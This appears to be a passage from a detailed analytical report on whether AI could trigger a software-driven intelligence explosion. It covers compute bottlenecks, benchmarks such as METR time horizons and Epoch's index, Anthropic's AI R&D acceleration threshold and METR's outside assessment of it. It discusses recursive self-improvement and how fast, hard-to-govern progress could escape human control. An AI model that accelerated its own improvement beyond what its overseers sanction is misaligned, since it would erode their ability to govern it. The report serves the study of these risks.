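If σ exceeds 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and r must exceed 1/(1−γ), or 2 in this example. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many researchers are added, so growth must eventually slow unless ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

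But a ceiling may still be very high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson works out an intermediate case in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. Suppose AI reached that ceiling immediately, with λ at 1, r at 1.2 and software efficiency tripling yearly beforehand. Progress would slow to its old rate after about a year, because ideas get harder to find. By then, software would be about 60 times as efficient, a gain that would normally take nearly four years. That isn't runaway growth, though it might look like it to people living through that year.

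### Why estimates of substitution disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if the companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, the two inputs must be easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion if r is high enough.

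Testing an idea for a frontier model may require a training run close to the size of that model, and those runs have grown enormously. So they then replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. Although each FLOP became cheaper, each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, which suggests they couldn't use people instead. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

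Both results come from just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The weakest data are on computing power used for research. For 2024, a news report put OpenAI's spending on it at a third of what the company spent on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption effectively fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is the input used in the second estimate. They acknowledge that it could make that estimate badly wrong. On the other hand, controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

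The data therefore don't favour either side by much. The answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, they can do a thousand times as many on the same hardware. In the model, a constant advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

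### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if the best algorithms help only large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews the evidence, most of which comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues. That paper measures efficiency by how much more computing power an older method needs to match a newer one. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. At the scale used when the Transformer was introduced in 2017, it was an estimated 91 times as efficient.

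The Chinchilla law, which led developers to train smaller models on more data, is a clearer example of a gain that small experiments can miss. Following it makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but improves efficiency tenfold or more at the largest scales, so a researcher who compared the two approaches only at 10^20 FLOP would have seen little reason to switch.

This matters for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. A million H100s running at a fifth of their peak speed would need about 29 days to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. In the same time, they could do five million runs of 10^20 FLOP. Automated researchers could thus test a vast number of ideas at small scale but very few at full scale. Forethought's November 2026 discussion between Tillman and Davidson takes up this difficulty, with the Transformer and mixture of experts as its examples. (A mixture-of-experts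 model uses only some of its parameters for each word, which saves computation.)

Human researchers already face the same limit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* examines which past advances depended on large amounts of computing power, but the researchers had too little of it to include a full mixture-of-experts model in their tests. The paper also cites DeepSeek as a case on the other side, because it had limited hardware but released algorithms that achieved frontier performance without frontier computing power.

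Researchers can sometimes get around the limit by comparing how quickly methods improve with compute. The Transformer's advantage grew between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, so someone who ran both sizes could have guessed that it would keep growing. AI systems could run many such series of experiments and might become better than people at extrapolating from them. But extrapolations can fail, and *On the Origin* relies on one itself. Epoch AI points out that the paper's experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, while its conclusions extend to 10^23.

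Past software progress also depended on growing computing power. *On the Origin* estimates that, as computing power grew, training became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and most of it would have come from the switch to the Transformer alone. Much of what analysts counted as software progress therefore came from running older algorithms on bigger computers, where they produced larger gains. A software explosion without more hardware would not have this source of progress.

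The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may make new kinds of algorithm worth finding. If so, past progress on small computers is a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with much more computing power. Many discoveries that nobody could make when training runs used 10^27 FLOP might be available to a software explosion that began at 10^32. In that case, ordinary hardware growth today would make a later software explosion more powerful, even if hardware growth had stopped by the time it began.

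Most of this evidence comes from the first stage of training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason by rewarding correct answers, probably also works better at large scale, because a small model that almost never succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. But no experiment has measured how the gain changes with computing power. Better data also weaken the case for a strict bottleneck. Epoch AI notes that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

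### What steady hardware growth rules out

Steady hardware growth is strong evidence against an explosion only if computing power limits software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two colleagues, considers the extreme case, in which the computing power used for experiments is the only input to software research, so extra AI researchers make no difference. In the long run, the growth rate of software is then proportional to that of experimental computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halved, software progress of 2.5-fold a year would eventually slow to about 1.6-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, software growth would keep slowing towards zero. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. Its conclusion that a software explosion is impossible follows from that assumption.

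If AI labour can easily replace experiments, steady hardware trends are only weak evidence against an acceleration in AI. A company could run AI researchers on its existing chips and increase its effective computing power many times over before buying another chip. Software efficiency could double every few weeks while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years and price-performance kept growing at 49% a year.

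In the intermediate case, limited computing power would stop the explosion, but perhaps only after a 60-fold gain. A sceptic who predicted that limit could still be wrong about the next few years, and a believer who predicted a dramatic burst could be wrong to expect it to continue without more chips.

The answer also affects how easily people could stop an intelligence explosion. Forethought argues that one driven by software would be faster and harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories, because governments couldn't slow it by refusing building permits. But if the most valuable algorithms work only at large scale, a legal limit on the size of training runs would slow software progress too. A proposed international agreement would set that limit at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.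 Forethought argues in its notes on scale that if much of this improvement depends on ever-larger training runs, the limit would work better than the agreement's drafters expected and the research ban would be less necessary.

Tillman and Davidson argue for publishing data that AI companies now keep private. The most useful records would show how often ideas that worked in small experiments also worked in full-sized models, and how that success rate changed as AI took over more of the research.

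## Measures used to judge whether an intelligence explosion is under way

An intelligence explosion driven by software could begin without any change in hardware, so analysts also look for signs of one in the economy, AI test results and AI companies' research. Research would speed up first, then new models would improve faster, and economic output and wages would change once people started using the models.

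### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, also devised economic tests of whether cheap computing is about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he argues that this depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other goods and other inputs to production. If it substitutes easily, spending shifts towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and average growth rises. If it doesn't, that part becomes so cheap that its share of spending shrinks, and slower sectors such as care and construction hold growth back.

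Nordhaus worked out what the economy should look like as a singularity approached and compared that with mostly American data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth rises | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Wage growth rises, because even a small share of an enormous output is a lot per worker | No |
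| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology's share of the capital stock rises | Yes, slowly |

Extrapolating the two positive trends, he found that a singularity would still be about a century away.

These tests detect an acceleration only after it has spread through the economy. In standard growth accounting, an input that earns a share s of all income and grows at a continuous rate g adds about s × g to the growth of output. AI computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year has a g of 0.92. If it earns 0.1% of world income, it adds 0.09 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the statistics. At 1% of income it adds 0.9 points, and at 10% it adds 9 points, which would be obvious. If AI's share of income grew fivefold a year, each tenfold increase would take 17 months. Productivity figures could therefore look normal until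 a year or two before growth became extraordinary.

The positive results also have other possible explanations. Expensive housing or weak competition can raise capital's share of income without any contribution from computers. AI capital expenditure has grown to almost 1% of world output since the end of Nordhaus's data. This has very likely raised information technology's share of the capital stock, but an investment bubble would have had the same effect.

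### Revenue and the price of computing power

AI companies' revenue responds sooner than national statistics. In his spring 2026 post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

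That growth rate rose every year, as runaway growth requires, but a shift in revenue toward the faster-growing company could explain the rise. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd proposes checking whether Anthropic's growth slows to OpenAI's rate now that Anthropic can't gain much more by taking OpenAI's customers.

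Todd also watches the price of renting chips. He estimates that an H100, which rented for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, companies might pay up to $500 an hour for that chip. Rents usually fell by around 30% a year until they rose in early 2026.

A software explosion should push chip rents up, since each chip would do more valuable work. This increase could hide the fall that faster chip production would cause, so rents are hard to interpret without separate data on chip supply.

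### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

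Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, whereas they previously doubled every seven. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Growth since 2024 has been much faster than before by any of these figures.

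An explosion would require doubling times to keep getting shorter, and it's less clear that they have. Anthropic gives the horizons of three of its Claude models, each released about a year after the last: 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't suggest a steady acceleration either.

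The task suite has since become too easy to use for answering the question. METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what the suite could measure. Todd says the longest task in the suite takes a person 30 hours. Measuring longer horizons requires new tasks that take skilled people weeks, and models may improve faster than METR can build these tasks.

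The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter and so easier to measure. Todd predicted in the spring that if Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, its 80% horizon would be about six hours. The measured horizon was three hours, still a large rise from about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result is at most weak evidence against an acceleration.

Horizons also depend heavily on the required success rate. Early estimates for Opus 4.6 were about 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Under the formula above, those values imply a k of about 0.53 and a horizon of only three minutes at 95%. An AI system that has to complete a long chain of research steps without help needs reliability that high at every step, unless it can detect and correct its own mistakes.

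The type of task matters as much. For software tasks whose results a computer can easily check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the 50% horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years. But METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

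### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses many benchmarks at once, 37 by Todd's count, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Its statistical model gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts a score of

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as some tests overlap.

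The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that it has climbed about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, with no clear further acceleration for the industry as a whole.

The index has no natural unit, like the Elo ratings that Felten and his readers argued about, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that progress is slow. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a rise of five points corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A rise of 14 to 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling about every four months, the same as Anthropic's figure. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures. An intelligence explosion should bend the line upwards repeatedly. A single bend would mean only that progress had moved to a faster steady rate.

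Like the estimates of software progress, the index becomes less reliable when developers tune models for the tests or the tests become too easy. Its results also depend on which trend a model is compared with. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it on trend for the industry. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's scores, which the industry chart converted so that models from other companies could be included. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own trend partly because Anthropic had previously been behind the industry trend.

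It would be harder to tune a model to make discoveries than to do well on benchmarks. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery. An intelligence explosion should raise that rate, but so would people searching harder. Public records may also miss the best algorithms, because AI companies can keep them secret.

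### OpenAI's success rates on research tasks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks AI is much worse at real research than benchmarks suggest. He relies on data OpenAI published on its internal research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were similar to the average for that period.

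Naam compares the horizon inside OpenAI with benchmark horizons. Epoch's rule of thumb would give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and GPT-6 Astra one of about 11 hours, which are 16 and 44 times as long. He accepts that the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but thinks the gap is far too large to ignore.

The level of the success rate is more convincing than its lack of a trend. Researchers usually give better models harder work, and two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how clearly they are specified. If the mix of tasks got harder from January to July, a flat success rate could hide real progress. Rerunning the same tasks on each new model would remove that problem. People may also step in because it is quicker than waiting for the model to recover, so a task completed with help isn't always one the model would have failed.

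By contrast, Anthropic reports that its Claude Code agent's success rate on the most open-ended problems rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

### How much research Claude does

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Todd extrapolates that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

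This share should rise before an explosion, so it is useful as an early warning. It can't measure the explosion itself, because it can't go above 100%. It also counts tasks without showing how much each one matters. If people still do 10% of the work, and that includes choosing what to research, they could hold up everything else. And Anthropic had its own models make the ratings.

Output per person is harder to measure. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies a gain of more than twofold for researchers, if each line is worth as much as before. Under a common economic formula, for example, someone who spends a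 third of their time coding and produces eight times as much code becomes twice as productive (8^(1/3) = 2). If half the code adds nothing, they become only 1.6 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. By autumn, people with access to the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such answers are unreliable. METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, and its review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Ryan Greenblatt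 of Redwood Research estimated that the true gain from Mythos was about 1.6 times, not four.

Fixed tests avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, models proposed the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour, and a judge that knew how the session ended compared the model's step with the researcher's. The judge preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test can compare models but can't show that Claude has better judgment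 than Anthropic's researchers.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of progress

Anthropic's safety policy combines several of these measures in a formal threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic's newest models don't seem close to doing. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before.

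The policy requires more than a doubling in the pace of progress. It compares that pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress the company has made without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, since hiring more people or buying more chips could also double the pace. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, which rules out a single step up to a faster steady rate.

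Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, because research also requires computing power. Todd calculates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold rise in productivity would not double the pace.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the METR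 and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still judged that the threshold had not been met. On 9 November it gave the same judgment for Claude Mythos 5.2 but warned that it was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The two November statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's trajectory.

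Acting on expectations makes sense for a warning threshold, because the research behind a faster trend is already months old by the time benchmarks confirm it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic didn't say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The announcement is evidence of what a well-informed company believes, which is much weaker evidence of acceleration than a measurement would be.

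### METR's investigation of Anthropic's pace

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

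METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

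The statistical interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that including unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late. Including internal models can also exaggerate the acceleration if analysts date older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training. At 15 points a year, dating a model three months earlier adds the equivalent of almost four points.

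METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called this a guess with substantial uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been 1.18, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and that people still led the work, using AI mostly as an assistant. It found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data.

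The public can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret. The redactions leave the benchmark trend as the main public evidence, although METR relied more on other data.

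### Whether AI caused the speedup

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation of the benchmark trend, which is that Anthropic may have adopted the same training methods as OpenAI, but later. Epoch's index sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same amount. On this account, two companies each doubled their speed once, at different times, and the industry as a whole did not double its speed twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

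This explanation fits the benchmark scores at least as well as METR's. It also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since part of Anthropic's gain would be catching up. But it doesn't account for the staff interviews or the internal data METR saw. METR itself thought non-AI causes were important in late 2025, and the two explanations differ mainly about what happened during 2026, when agents became much more useful.

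dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. A sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points quite well. If much of the change was a jump, Anthropic may have gained it by building an unusually large model, as Todd suggested in the spring, and it can't repeat that every few months. (METR ruled out a jump with no change in slope.)

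Future scores could help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic caught up by adopting better training methods, its progress should settle at the new rate. If AI is now driving the research, the rate should rise again, and its next doubling should take less time than the last. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further.

Anthropic's precautions could make that comparison harder. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Slower progress in 2027 might then reflect caution rather than weaker feedback from AI to research.

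### How strong the feedback loop is

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill have modeled how AI speeds up AI research and whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. The answer depends on how much AI currently contributes to that research, which the surveys and METR's investigation try to establish.

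One simple definition of the loop's strength allows a rough check. Suppose each unit of AI progress makes AI a better researcher, and so leads to k further units. Those lead to k² more, and so on. Total progress is then

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

times what people would have achieved alone. The total is finite if k is less than 1, and the loop sustains itself at k = 1. If AI currently makes progress s times as fast, k equals 1 − 1/s.

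| Speedup from AI | Basis | k | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 to 1.3 | Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 4 to 8 |
| 1.2 | Todd, spring 2026 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1.6 | METR's growth of 1.9, with 80% of the rise due to AI | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 1.1 to 2.1 | METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9, with 80% of the rise due to AI | 0.07 to 0.52 | 14 to 1.9 |

On this definition, Naam's estimate amounts to a speedup of 11% to 25%, close to what Todd and Greenblatt thought before METR's investigation. If METR's central figures are right, by October the loop was already two to four times as strong as Naam believed, though still too weak to sustain itself. His estimate is still within METR's full range.

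The calculation assumes that k stays constant, but it will probably rise as AI takes over more of the work and fall as the remaining ideas get harder to find. The speedup also includes the effect of spending. A company that rents more chips to run its AI researchers will see a larger s even if no model has improved, just as the surge in hardware sales came from bigger budgets. To isolate the loop, analysts would need to know how much better models speed up research when spending on agents stays the same. METR has seen data on that spending, but the public has not.

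### When each measure would move

The last table lists these measures alongside the hardware ones. "Before" marks measures that should change while AI is still taking over research, "during" marks those that should change as AI progress accelerates, and "after" marks those that should change only once the acceleration has spread to factories or the wider economy. If chip production drove the explosion, part of this order would reverse, because construction times and chip sales would change early.

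| Measure | Latest value | When it would move in a software explosion | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Before | Counts tasks, whatever their importance |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | About 15 minutes | Before | Researchers may assign harder tasks to better models |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | During | Catching up with rivals looks the same |
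| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 14 to 15 points a year | During | Benchmarks become too easy, and companies tune for them |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours | During | The task suite has reached its ceiling |
| Rent for an H100 | Up 30% in four months in early 2026 | During | Shortages also raise rents |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Growing eightfold a year in early 2026 | During or after | A changing mix of companies raises the growth rate |
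| Time from the start of a chip design to tape-out | About two years | After | Companies rarely publish it |
| Computing power added each quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year | After | Higher spending also raises it |
| Price-performance of AI chips | Growing 49% a year | After | Profit margins and new chip generations distort it |
| Transistors per chip | Doubling about every two years | After | Depends on what counts as one chip |
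| Nordhaus's tests | Two of the six above positive | After | AI's share of the economy is still small |
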